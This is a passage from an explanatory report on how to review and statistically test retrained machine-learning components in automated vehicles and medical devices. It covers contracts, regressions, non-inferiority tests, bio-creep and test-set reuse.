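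Leveson's argument also supports whole-system testing less than it seems to. Tests of a single component or the entire vehicle compare software with its requirements, so they cannot show that the requirements are right. Leveson and Thomas consider certification after the fact impractical for large, complex systems. They want engineers to design safety in from the start and record their assumptions so that somebody can check them when the system changes. For a retrained detector, this means reopening the hazard analysis as well as driving more test kilometres.

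The evidence for the argument comes from accident investigations. Leveson reports that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents examined over four decades was caused by a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Most of that software was presumably written line by line to a specification. A learned detector that misses a pedestrian fails differently, because the requirement to detect people is correct and the detector does not meet it. Testing the component should therefore catch a larger share of the dangerous failures in a learned detector than those investigations suggest.

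Leveson also distrusts calculated risk figures, because nearly every accident happened in a system whose risk assessment had ruled it out. Accident reports cannot show how often such assessments were right, since they leave out systems that had no accidents. Leveson's technical objection is that the assessments usually treat failures as independent. The modular calculation for the invented vehicle avoids this assumption by adding the two failure rates, but it leaves out accidents in which neither part fails, such as the one behind the van.

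Leveson and Thomas add that almost all accidents occur after some type of change. That is a good reason to examine changes carefully, but it does not show how much of the system to examine after each one. In a fleet with monthly updates, every accident happens within about a month of a change, whether or not the change caused it.

### Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

An engineer normally verifies a component by comparing it with a specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. Rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and people also need examples. The training images can't replace a specification because they are a finite collection that may not represent conditions on the road, whereas a specification also covers cases that nobody has collected.

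Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still work when a component lacks a specification or an interpretable implementation, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers can understand the implementation but have no specification, about half of each kind remain usable. If they have a specification but cannot interpret the implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation, so it loses methods for both reasons.

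Their remedy is a partial specification, a set of rules such as that a detector should never report a pedestrian ten metres tall. Pai mentions research that derives reliability requirements from image changes that do not affect human vision. If people still recognize a pedestrian after a slight blur, the detector should too. Engineers can check these rules on new images after every retraining, but a detector could obey all of them and still miss a person in an unusual costume.

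The contract therefore rests on an empirical claim. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use "perception contracts" that separate this claim from the part engineers can prove. Let x be the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, e the environment, such as fog or rain, and h(x, e) what the perception component reports. The contract M(x) is the set of reports allowed in state x, and R is a set of safe states. Two conditions must hold:

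- **Conformance:** for every x in R and every environment covered, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** from any x in R, if the controller acts on any report in M(x), the next state is also in R.

Correctness corresponds to the first premise of the modular argument and conformance to the second. Earlier work on these contracts checked conformance only against data.

Miao and colleagues tested a related idea on simulated cruise control, in which existing networks estimated the vehicle's position in its lane and the distance to the car ahead. They took 45 scenarios in which errors in these estimates had led to safety violations. They then added a network, trained on data about the errors, to work out which true states could have produced each estimate, and the controller acted on the riskiest of those states. This kept the vehicle safe in 33 scenarios and lengthened those journeys by an average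 of 2.8%. They suspect that the other twelve failed because the description of the errors they had built from data did not match the real errors. A manufacturer using this method would have to check the added network as well after retraining the original ones, because it was trained on the old version's errors.

Advocates of modular certification can fairly answer that whole-system certification has the same difficulty. A test drive also samples a small part of the world, and nobody has a complete definition of safe driving. Recordings let engineers show a detector far more pedestrians in a day than a test vehicle would meet. Zheng and colleagues add that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports and unstated expectations, so they suggest using large AI models to propose requirements, which people and formal checks would then validate. This might fill gaps in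 a component's contract or in the requirements for a whole vehicle. The specification problem favours whole-system review only when a vehicle test can measure something that a component test cannot, such as how far from a pedestrian the vehicle stopped.

### Parts tuned to the old model's errors

Engineers tune the software around a detector by observing how the current detector behaves. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that keeps tracking a stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five further misses lead to a crash. Whether nine is a sensible limit depends on how long the detector's runs of misses usually last, and retraining can change that.

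False detections can cause a similar problem. Suppose the engineers had set the core of the invented vehicle to brake only after two successive reports, because most of the old detector's false reports lasted a single frame. In 10,000 kilometres, the old detector made 1,000 false reports, of which 1% lasted longer than one frame, so the vehicle braked needlessly ten times. Over the same distance, the retrained detector makes 400, but 10% of them last longer than one frame because it responds to steady reflections on wet roads. The vehicle now brakes needlessly 40 times, even though the detector is more accurate and the core has not changed.

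In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found such an effect in an experiment with real driving images. One model estimated depth from a pair of cameras, and separate detectors used those estimates to find cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with a version trained to minimize a different error, which reduced the average depth error on test data from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors on the new depth estimates so that the detectors could adapt to the change.

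The table shows average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false reports. Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet are two detector designs.

| Retrained detector | Old depth model | More accurate depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
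| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained only on people within 20 m | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained only on people within 20 m | 44.1 | 46.1 |

Three of the first four scores fell. The fourth barely moved, although the same detector lost about two points when the researchers scored it on a view from above. Wu and colleagues explain the results by dividing a detector's avoidable error into three parts:

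avoidable error = error from the depth estimates + error from the detector's design + error from limited training

The new depth model was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range. Most cars were far away, so worse depth estimates probably made the car detectors less accurate.

The researchers trained the pedestrian detectors on people at all distances but tested them only on people within 20 metres, where the new depth estimates were better. The noisier estimates for distant people apparently made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed distant people from the training data, the better depth model improved both detectors, as the last two rows show, so the loss had come from the second or third part of the sum.

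The errors of two models can also cancel out. Suppose a vehicle averages two distance estimates, one of which is two metres too long and the other two metres too short. The average is exact. If engineers correct only the estimate that is too short, the average becomes one metre too long, and the vehicle brakes late.

Wu and colleagues showed that a better score for one component can accompany a worse result for the next, even after engineers retrain the next one. A certified core cannot be adapted in this way unless somebody reopens its approval. The study used one dataset and changed the training objective instead of adding images, so it does not show how often a monthly update would have this effect.

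Modular certification could have rejected the new depth model, which got worse far away, if the contract had set a separate limit for each range of distances instead of one limit on the average score. But few engineers would have guessed that detecting people within 20 metres depended on depth estimates beyond 20 metres. They would have needed to test the combined system to learn which limit to write.

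Wu and colleagues also recommend tightening the interface, for example by calibrating a model's confidence scores so that detections with a score of 0.6 are correct about 60% of the time. In the invented vehicle, calibration would help keep the core's threshold of 0.6 meaningful after each retraining, but it would not control how long false reports last.

### Users who have learned the old version's mistakes

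In medicine, the system includes the people who use the device. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) argues that regulators should assess how software performs together with clinicians, hospital procedures and insurers' payment rules. For example, a doctor who is free to overrule the software may seldom do so if the insurer pays only for what the software recommends. The paper cites a study in which doctors using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms performed no better than without it, and in some ways worse.

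Their main example, from the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, is a patient monitor like the one described earlier. Its retrained version can raise the alarm 15 minutes before the patient becomes unstable. Nurses who respond to such an alarm and find a patient who seems well may begin to ignore it, and a test of the software alone would not reveal this.

Users also learn where a particular version fails. Suppose the old version of the hypothetical CT software misses ten of every 100 bleeds, all near the base of the skull. Radiologists have learned to check that area themselves and find eight of the ten, so two go unnoticed. The new version misses only six, but they are scattered, so the radiologists find only two of them. The number of unnoticed bleeds rises from two to four, even though the software misses fewer.

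*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this effect in an online game. Paid workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. A worker gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Working out the answer without the AI earned nothing. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, so workers could learn when to trust it.

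Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. The workers' results improved when the new version failed on only some of the objects the old one had got wrong. When it made new kinds of mistakes, they did worse than they would have with the less accurate old version. Their results settled again once they had learned the new pattern, but users of a model with monthly releases might have to learn a new pattern twelve times a year.

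The payments made new mistakes especially costly. A worker who always knew when to trust the AI could expect to earn about 15 cents more from the update over the remaining 75 objects, less than the penalty for one error. The researchers chose these payments to imitate high-stakes decisions, where one mistake can outweigh many small gains. Still, results from online workers sorting invented objects are weak evidence of how much an update would disturb an experienced radiologist.

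Users may not notice that they need to adapt. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures, but a radiologist told only of "improved performance" won't know where to look more carefully.

The modular side can reply by adding a limit on new mistakes to the contract. Bansal and colleagues measured the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also got right. In three datasets on crime, credit and hospital deaths, this share was only 40% to 76% after they increased the training examples from 200 to 5,000. A monthly update would normally be a much smaller change. Adding a penalty for new mistakes during training raised the share, at first with little loss of accuracy. Such a limit protects users' experience without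 a new user study each month, but it does not address the early alarm, which changes what the nurses have to do.

Gerke and colleagues point out that more autonomous systems can be more predictable in this respect, because the result doesn't depend on how a user responds to the software. The invented vehicle drives itself, so no driver has to relearn its errors. In a car with driver assistance, a driver who has learned that the old version brakes late for cyclists may be watching for the wrong thing after an overnight update.

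### Driving systems without a separate perception component

Some vehicles may have no separate perception component. In an end-to-end system, a single trained network turns camera images into a path or commands for steering and speed. The network does not have to pass a "pedestrian ahead" message from one part to another, so engineers have no interface at which to test a contract. The network may also mark pedestrians on a display, but its driving does not necessarily depend on that output.

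Tesla described version 12 of its driver-assistance software, released in 2024, as a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. The British company Wayve also builds its driving software around end-to-end learning. One safety argument for training everything together is that, as Wu and colleagues note, it can sometimes prevent an improvement in one model from making the next one perform worse, because the later model's errors help to train the earlier one.

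Tesla has long published the average distance its cars travel between crashes, which is evidence about the whole system in use. But this average covers past driving and mixes software versions, roads and drivers, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether next month's version is ready.

Participants in the seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues considered modular designs easier to explain than "black box" ones, but left open how much performance developers should give up for that. They thought formal models of neural networks were unlikely to become feasible, but that mathematical methods could help specify monitors and protective software around the networks. A manufacturer could therefore certify a separate emergency brake with its own radar and keep that approval when it retrains the driving network. The approval would cover only the hazards that braking can prevent. For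 others, such as turning into the wrong lane, the manufacturer would have to examine the whole vehicle again with every new version of the network.

### What whole-system review costs

Reviewing the whole system for every update delays updates that fix problems as well as those that make the system worse. It can also discourage manufacturers from proposing updates. Gerke and colleagues predicted this for makers of medical AI, who would save money and effort by leaving a model alone. Proposing an update also suggests that the current version is deficient, which is awkward if the regulator then refuses the new one or takes a long time to decide. They did not measure how many updates manufacturers had abandoned.

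The number of qualified assessors is another limit. Suppose an assessor needs ten working days to review the hypothetical detector with a few tests of the vehicle, and 120 to review the whole vehicle. At twelve reviews a year, one person could handle the component reviews, which would take 120 days. Whole-vehicle reviews would take 1,440 days and occupy about seven people full time for one manufacturer.

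The manufacturer could combine three months of changes into one release to reduce the number of reviews. Reviewers would then have to separate the effects of more changes each time, and a repair finished in January might wait until March. Leveson and Thomas also warn that when validation comes late, companies look for minor patches that they can argue are safe enough, because a better solution would require too much rework. An expensive review at the end of every update gives companies the same incentive to choose minor patches.

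Regulators would have to do even more to assess the full system in medicine. Gerke and colleagues suggest that a regulator might have to approve software hospital by hospital, taking account of staffing, training and payment rules. They compare this to how Britain's fertility regulator licenses individual clinics for certain treatments. They conclude that today's regulators lack the expertise and resources to do this, and propose smaller steps, such as studying how clinicians respond to the software, monitoring how people use it and requiring training.

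### When to widen the review

A workable rule is to start with the component and widen the review when a specified finding appears. For each update, the manufacturer runs the contract tests and a short, fixed set of tests on the whole vehicle. The manufacturer and assessor agree in advance which findings require a wider review, so that nobody can dismiss them when a release is due. The list below combines the objections in this section with the conditions for modular approval.

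| Finding | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| The new version fails a contract test, or needs a weaker contract | The core's safety proof and the whole system |
| The output has a new format, or its confidence scores mean something different | Every part that reads the output, then the whole system |
| Errors last longer, or coincide more often with failures of a backup | Trackers, filters and backups, then the whole system under those conditions |
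| Engineers have retuned or retrained a downstream part | That part and the whole system |
| The operational design domain or intended use is wider | The hazard analysis and the whole system |
| The manufacturer has changed a sensor or the way the system combines sensors | The contract, the hazard analysis and the whole system |
| Users see something new or have to respond differently | The system with representative users |
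| An accident or near miss occurs although every part met its contract | The contract itself and the hazard analysis |
| The design has no interface that engineers can test | The whole system, with every update |

Abrecht and colleagues' analysis of perception assumes a fixed set of sensors and a fixed way of combining them, because changing either could alter each component's task or importance. This is a reason to examine the whole system again when the sensors change.

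The short vehicle tests are necessary even when no finding on the list appears, because the list can't include hidden couplings. If a test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer should widen the review until it can explain it. A full review once a year would also give assessors a chance to reconsider the contract. If three of the invented manufacturer's twelve updates needed a whole-vehicle review, including the annual one, the assessors would spend 450 days a year on all twelve, or a little over two people's time.

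Medical device manufacturers already have to test more than the retrained model in some cases. The FDA's guidance on PCCPs calls for testing the entire device where applicable, in addition to the impact assessment that every plan contains.

Under this rule, the night-image update would begin as a component review, since the cameras, output format and operational design domain are the same. If the tests then showed that false reports from wet roads lasted longer than before, the manufacturer would have to examine the decision to brake and test the whole vehicle on wet roads. It could keep the results of the brakes' track tests. Raising the core's confidence threshold to suppress the false reports would count as retuning a downstream part and reopen the core's approval. Retraining the detector with more images of wet roads would leave the core unchanged, but the manufacturer would have to start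 again with the contract tests.

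## Testing the retrained version against its predecessors

A component review depends mainly on an offline test, in which engineers run the retrained detector on recorded cases before it reaches any vehicle. As well as checking that the new version scores well, the manufacturer has to compare it with the version the assessors approved and the later one drivers already rely on. It has to repeat this every month without reusing the same test data so often that the scores become unreliable.

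### The order of the test

The test has five steps, and the first comes before anybody trains the new version.

1. The manufacturer writes down the claim, the metric, the subgroups it will score separately and the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance at which a new version still counts as no worse than the old.
2. It stores the test cases where the model's developers cannot reach them.
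3. It runs the old and new versions on the same cases.
4. It applies the rule from step 1 and accepts or rejects the new version.
5. It records the result, including failures and candidates it abandoned.

For a medical device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the modification protocol sets most of this in advance. The maker of the hypothetical vehicle does not have to do the same, but a manager who sees a loss of 1.8 percentage points before choosing a margin will probably find 2 points reasonable.

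For the invented detector, the claim might be that the new version's sensitivity, here the share of pedestrians it reports in time to brake, is less than 2 percentage points below the old version's. Each test case should be a whole encounter with a pedestrian, because scoring frames separately hides runs of consecutive misses. The margin also needs to be justified in terms of harm. If the test cases were typical of the road, a 2-point loss among the 50,000 pedestrians the fleet meets after dark each month would mean 1,000 more late or missed detections each month. Few assessors would accept that for a driverless vehicle, but the 2-point margin is used here to keep the arithmetic simple.

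### How many cases a non-inferiority test needs

An ordinary comparison tests whether two versions differ. With 50 cases, it will usually find no significant difference, even if the new version is a good deal worse. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least a set margin. The manufacturer has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption, so testing too few cases makes the new version less likely to pass.

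The manufacturer chooses two probabilities. Suppose it allows a 2.5% chance that a version exactly 2 points worse will pass, and wants a 90% chance that an equally good version will pass. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 1.28. If the old version finds 95% of pedestrians and each version runs on its own set of cases, each set needs:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 2,500

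That makes 5,000 cases in all. Running both versions on the same cases takes far fewer, because a pedestrian whom both detect, or both miss, adds nothing to the difference between them. Only disagreements matter. If the versions disagree on 4% of cases, the test needs:

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.04 / 0.02² ≈ 1,050

The two versions will disagree on about 42 of those 1,050 cases. The new version passes if it loses at most eight more cases than it gains, as with 25 lost and 17 gained. It fails with 26 lost and 16 gained, because the data no longer rule out a loss of 2 points.

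The manufacturer does not know the rate of disagreement before the test, so a cautious estimate is wise. If the rate turns out to be 8%, the test needs 2,100 cases. The margin has a larger effect on the number of cases needed. Testing for a loss of 0.1 points, with 4% disagreement, would take about 420,000 cases.

Only scans with a bleed help measure the CT software's sensitivity. If one scan in ten has a bleed, getting 1,050 scans with bleeds requires about 10,500 scans, each with a reference diagnosis. Specificity needs a separate test on the scans without a bleed, since the software could find more bleeds by marking more scans. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will check that an improvement in one measure does not worsen the other unacceptably.

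Another weakness of non-inferiority tests, which ordinary tests lack, is that anything that makes the two versions look more alike helps the new one pass. Suppose the new version scores 4 points lower than the old one on 1,000 difficult encounters. Adding 1,000 easy encounters that both versions handle perfectly would reduce the measured loss to 2 points. Dropping cases that were hard to label has a similar effect. The written plan should therefore specify the mix of cases as well as the margin.

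### Gains that hide losses

Suppose the invented manufacturer tests its retrained detector on 10,000 pedestrians and misses fall from 500 to 450.

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detected** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old version missed** | 250 | 250 |

Sensitivity rises from 95% to 95.5%, and the statistics support a real gain of between 0.1 and 0.9 points. The update easily passes the non-inferiority test and would also pass a superiority test. But it misses 200 people whom the old version detected, and a report that gave only the two totals would omit these regressions.

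There is no natural standard for how many regressions are too many. Two detectors with these scores and unrelated errors would produce about 430 regressions, so 200 suggests that the new version still tends to miss some of the same cases as its predecessor. An update that fixed 60 cases and broke ten would also leave 450 misses, with far less disruption.

*Positive-Congruent Training* measures regressions as a share of all cases, here 2%. It also describes how developers can reduce them by penalizing the new network during retraining for departing from the old one's output, with more weight on examples that the old one got right. Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduces regressions, because some come from random variation in a single training run. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* adapts the penalty to models that developers retrain repeatedly.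 A stronger penalty leaves the new version less room to improve, and averaging several networks takes more computing time, which the detector's interface contract may not allow.

Engineers still need to look at the remaining cases, even after using these methods. A regression on somebody standing well back on the pavement matters less than one on a child in the road, so they should review all 200 and agree beforehand which kinds would block a release.

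Many companies also keep a library of fixed scenarios that every version must pass. Berglund, Grube and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems*, interviewing nine employees from five teams at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of automated driving software. Retraining often made existing tests fail because the model's predictions had changed. For example, a test might fail because the car intervened slightly earlier or later than the test specified, even though it still met the requirements. Testers then had to work with other teams to determine whether the failure revealed a fault or the test was out of date.

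Berglund and colleagues sensibly recommend tests that tolerate acceptable variation, but a team under pressure to release can hide a real regression by widening the tolerance. To guard against this in the invented vehicle, engineers could derive the latest acceptable braking time from the stopping distance before they see the new model's results, and have someone outside the team approve any later change to that limit.

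### Ten acceptable losses in a row

Testing each version only against the previous one lets the small losses described earlier add up. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates can lower sensitivity from 95% to 85%. A statistical test does not prevent this. In the paired test with 1,050 cases, a version that is truly one point worse passes more than a third of the time, because the test is designed to rule out losses of 2 points or more.

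The FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the latest modified version. Each comparison can catch a decline that the other misses. Suppose both comparisons allow a drop of up to 2 points and the tests measure sensitivity exactly. A detector approved at 95% sensitivity improves to 98% over six months, then falls to 94% after its seventh retraining. The seventh version passes the comparison with the original but fails the comparison with the latest version, because users would lose 4 points at once. If sensitivity instead declined slowly, each version could pass the comparison with the one before it, but any version below 93% would fail the comparison with the original.

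A detector that has improved to 98% can still fall back to 93% in one-point steps, with every version passing both comparisons. A manufacturer that wants to keep its improvements also has to compare each new version with the best earlier one.

### The bio-creep simulations

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when each drug in a series proves non-inferior to the previous one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for software that gives yes-or-no diagnoses. They counted a new version as acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than 5 points below the reference version's and at least one of them was higher.

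Of the six policies compared, two (BAC and BABR) limit errors over a series of updates. BAC (bad approval count) tests each candidate against every version approved so far, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. It also limits the statistical error allowed in each test, so that the expected number of bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds stays at or below 0.2. BABR works in much the same way but adds to the error allowance each time a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

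The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. In the first, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that worsened alternated between candidates, which made the decline easy to overlook. In the second, the candidates improved for 15 rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. In the third, the developer retrained on a growing set of data.

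| Policy | Compares the candidate with | Steady decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Growing data: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; never updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Nothing; approves everything | Useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
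| BAC | All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | All approved versions | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, Reset approved about nine updates, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by around 7 points. Baseline avoided that decline, but in the second simulation it approved about 42 updates and most of the earlier gains were lost. BAC and BABR avoided both declines. The FDA's double comparison addresses the weaknesses of Reset and Baseline.

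In the third simulation, that protection delayed improvements. Every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%, but the stricter ones took longer to reach it, so patients would have spent more time with an inferior version. Approving every update gave the best average, because nearly every candidate was an improvement. A manufacturer with a long record of good updates could reasonably cite this result to argue for a lighter test, but it would still have to show that its next update resembles the earlier ones.

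The numbers depend on scenarios that Feng and colleagues designed, the first of them to provoke bio-creep. The policies also need new labelled cases in every round and assume that the patient population stays much the same. When the simulation made inferior candidates look better at certain times, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, against 77% for the original version left unchanged. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for populations that change. The weakness is serious for a pedestrian detector, whose surroundings change with the seasons, because a version that does well on July recordings may not deserve approval for December.

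A more limited update can come with a stronger guarantee. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes two procedures, developed by the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA's research office, that continually recalibrate or revise an existing model's predictions while guaranteeing that the result is non-inferior to the original. This is a much smaller change than retraining a detector on new images. In a study of lung disease risk, both procedures did better than the unchanged model.

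Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### Twenty chances to pass

Even without any decline from one version to the next, repeated testing gives bad versions more chances. Suppose 20 updates are each exactly 2 points worse than the reference, and the manufacturer tests each on fresh cases with a 2.5% chance of error. The probability that at least one passes is:

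1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has an error rate of 0.125%, and the overall chance of a bad approval stays below 2.5%. The correction requires a larger sample, about 1,850 paired cases instead of 1,050.

A correction for repeated testing works only if the manufacturer counts every test. If the developers train five candidates each month and submit the best, they have run five tests, and the chance that at least one unacceptable candidate passes is about 12%. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* points out that researchers who share a dataset often cannot know how many tests others have already run on it. A manufacturer that owns its test data can keep a complete count if it logs abandoned candidates as carefully as released ones.

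### Using the same test cases again

Testing the hypothetical detector on fresh cases every month would require 12,600 newly labelled encounters a year, before any correction for repeated tests. Fresh cases are even scarcer in medicine. Alexej Gossmann, an FDA researcher, told Diagnostics World News (2019) that each evaluation must be independent of all the data the algorithm has seen, but that good datasets are limited and developers are tempted to reuse them.

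When developers reuse a test set, they gradually learn what raises the score. They keep features that helped only on those particular cases, so the model performs better on the test set than in actual use.

In 2021, Gossmann and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 30 rounds of retraining for five types of classifier, using the same test set throughout. The simulation code is in *ThresholdoutAUC*, a repository from DIDSR, an FDA research division. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. According to the FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, the measured AUC became substantially higher than the true one when developers simply reused a relatively small test set. The group also ran an experiment on detecting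 bleeding in head CT scans, the task of the hypothetical CT software.

Their remedy builds on the "reusable holdout". Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that developers may consult the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single case. One version, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added. Developers can therefore detect overfitting while learning little about the test cases. In Gossmann and colleagues' experiments, the method reduced the bias, but the noise made each reported score less certain. With a 2-point margin and a small test set, that uncertainty could decide the result.

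Another approach is to tell the developers only whether a version passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, show that even this reveals too much about the test data if nobody corrects for it. They simulated a developer who started with the best possible model and proposed 50 harmful changes. The developer altered one irrelevant part of the model at a time and, whenever a change passed, altered that part further in the same direction. The test set had 100 cases, and each test allowed a 10% chance of error. At least one harmful change passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated an AUC at least 0.02 higher than the original's, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

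To correct for this, a statistician has to consider every sequence of passes and failures the developer might have responded to. Fifteen rounds allow 32,767 different tests, and dividing a 10% chance of error among them leaves about three in a million for each, so almost no update could pass. Feng and colleagues recover much of the lost power in two ways. When an update passes, they reassign its share of the permitted error to later tests. They also account for how similar successive versions are, since two nearly identical models are not two independent chances of a mistake.

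In the most powerful method, the developer writes down in advance exactly how it would retrain the model if it never saw a test result. The closer the real updates stay to that procedure, the smaller the correction. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds of mostly good updates, the simple correction approved an average of two updates and reached a final AUC of 0.75, while this method approved an average of 5.5 and reached 0.80. On real intensive-care data, with models predicting dangerously low blood pressure, the methods ranked in the same order but differed less. This method suits routine monthly retraining well because the manufacturer already has a procedure and mostly follows it.

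Some evidence suggests that the danger is smaller in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants repeatedly checked their models against one test set before a final ranking on another, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Entrants had a strong incentive to raise their public scores, so this is a fair challenge to the simulations, including the one in which a developer deliberately tried to overfit to 100 cases. But competitions last a limited time, whereas a manufacturer may keep the same test set for years, and even an effect that is small on average can exceed a narrow margin.

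To learn why the new detector regressed and missed 200 people, engineers have to look at the recordings, which are then no longer independent test data. The manufacturer should move them to the development set and replace them with new cases of the same kind. It could also keep a second test set out of the monthly tests and use it once a year to check whether scores on the monthly set have come to overstate the detector's performance.

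### Subgroups

A retrained version can pass overall and still perform worse for a particular group of people. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the earlier test were children, and the old version missed 25 of them. The new version detects 10 of those 25 but misses 30 children the old one detected, so it misses 45 in all. Sensitivity for children falls from 95% to 91%, even though the overall score rises.

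The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate. Testing each subgroup properly requires a separate set of 1,050 cases. With 100 cases and 4% disagreement, a test can reliably show only that the loss is smaller than about 6.5 points. Widening the margin for small groups would let more updates through, but it would give the least protection to the people the manufacturer knows least about.

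Requiring a pass in every subgroup makes good versions more likely to fail, though it does not increase the chance of approving a bad one. If a version exactly as good as its predecessor has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten subgroups, and the results are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 90% would take about 1,800 cases per subgroup. A manufacturer does better to choose a few subgroups that the hazard analysis identifies, such as children and people in dark clothing, and collect enough cases for those. For the rest, it can report the results without a formal pass mark and investigate any large drop.

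### Keeping the test set current and difficult

Test sets also become outdated. If a test set contains no small electric scooters, a version can keep scoring 95% on it while missing more and more of the people on the road as scooters become more common. The FDA expects medical device manufacturers to explain how they will add to or replace older test data so that results represent current patients and medical practice.

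When test cases are replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose the March version scored 95.0% on the old set but scores only 92.8% on a new set that includes scooters. If the April version scores 93.5% on the new set, it does better than the March version on the same cases, even though its score is below 95.0%. The manufacturer therefore has to keep the original and the latest version in working order, with their supporting software, and rerun both whenever the test set changes.

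Representative test cases include few of the rare situations that cause the most harm. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose adding cases chosen to expose weaknesses. Engineers look for combinations of conditions missing from the test set, or add noise to existing images, and keep the new cases if they lower the model's score. Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop sign recognizer and on software that finds railway tracks in images, and both scored lower on the enlarged test sets.

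A lower score shows that the new cases are harder, but not that they matter. Absurd images would lower it too, and Sahu and Carlan say that engineers should discard combinations that are too unlikely, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. Choosing cases because one version failed on them also biases a comparison against that version, since its successor will probably do better on them by chance. The invented manufacturer should therefore keep difficult cases in a separate set. It can then use the representative set to estimate how often the detector fails and the difficult set to help find regressions in dangerous situations.

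### When replay and simulation count as evidence

Replaying recordings through both versions gives sound evidence of what each detector reports, because the detector's output does not affect the recorded images. It cannot show what the vehicle would have done next if the new version had braked. For medical devices, the FDA asks whether testing on a database is enough or whether someone has to use the device.

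A simulator can show what happens after the vehicle brakes, and it can produce scenes too dangerous to stage. However, its images are artificial, and a retrained network may react to them differently from its predecessor. The manufacturer can check this by rebuilding real scenes in the simulator and running both versions on the real scenes and the copies. If the new version detects 3 percentage points more of the pedestrians than the old one in the real scenes, and about 3 points more in the copies, the simulator is a reasonable guide to the difference between the versions in such scenes. If the gain is 8 points in the copies, the simulator overstates the improvement. The manufacturer needs to repeat this check after each retraining, at least on a sample, because a simulator that matches real results for one network may not match them for the next.

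Simulated results deserve the most weight when they reveal a failure that engineers can confirm on a track or in real recordings. A simulated pass in heavy rain is weak support for a release if there are no real recordings of heavy rain to compare it with.

### What a mathematical proof can carry over

Tests check only the cases they include, whereas formal verification can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs. For example, an engineer might prove that the detector still reports the pedestrian in a particular image when the brightness changes by up to 5%. The verification software calculates limits on the output of each part of the network and divides the problem into smaller ones until the limits are tight enough to show whether the statement is true.

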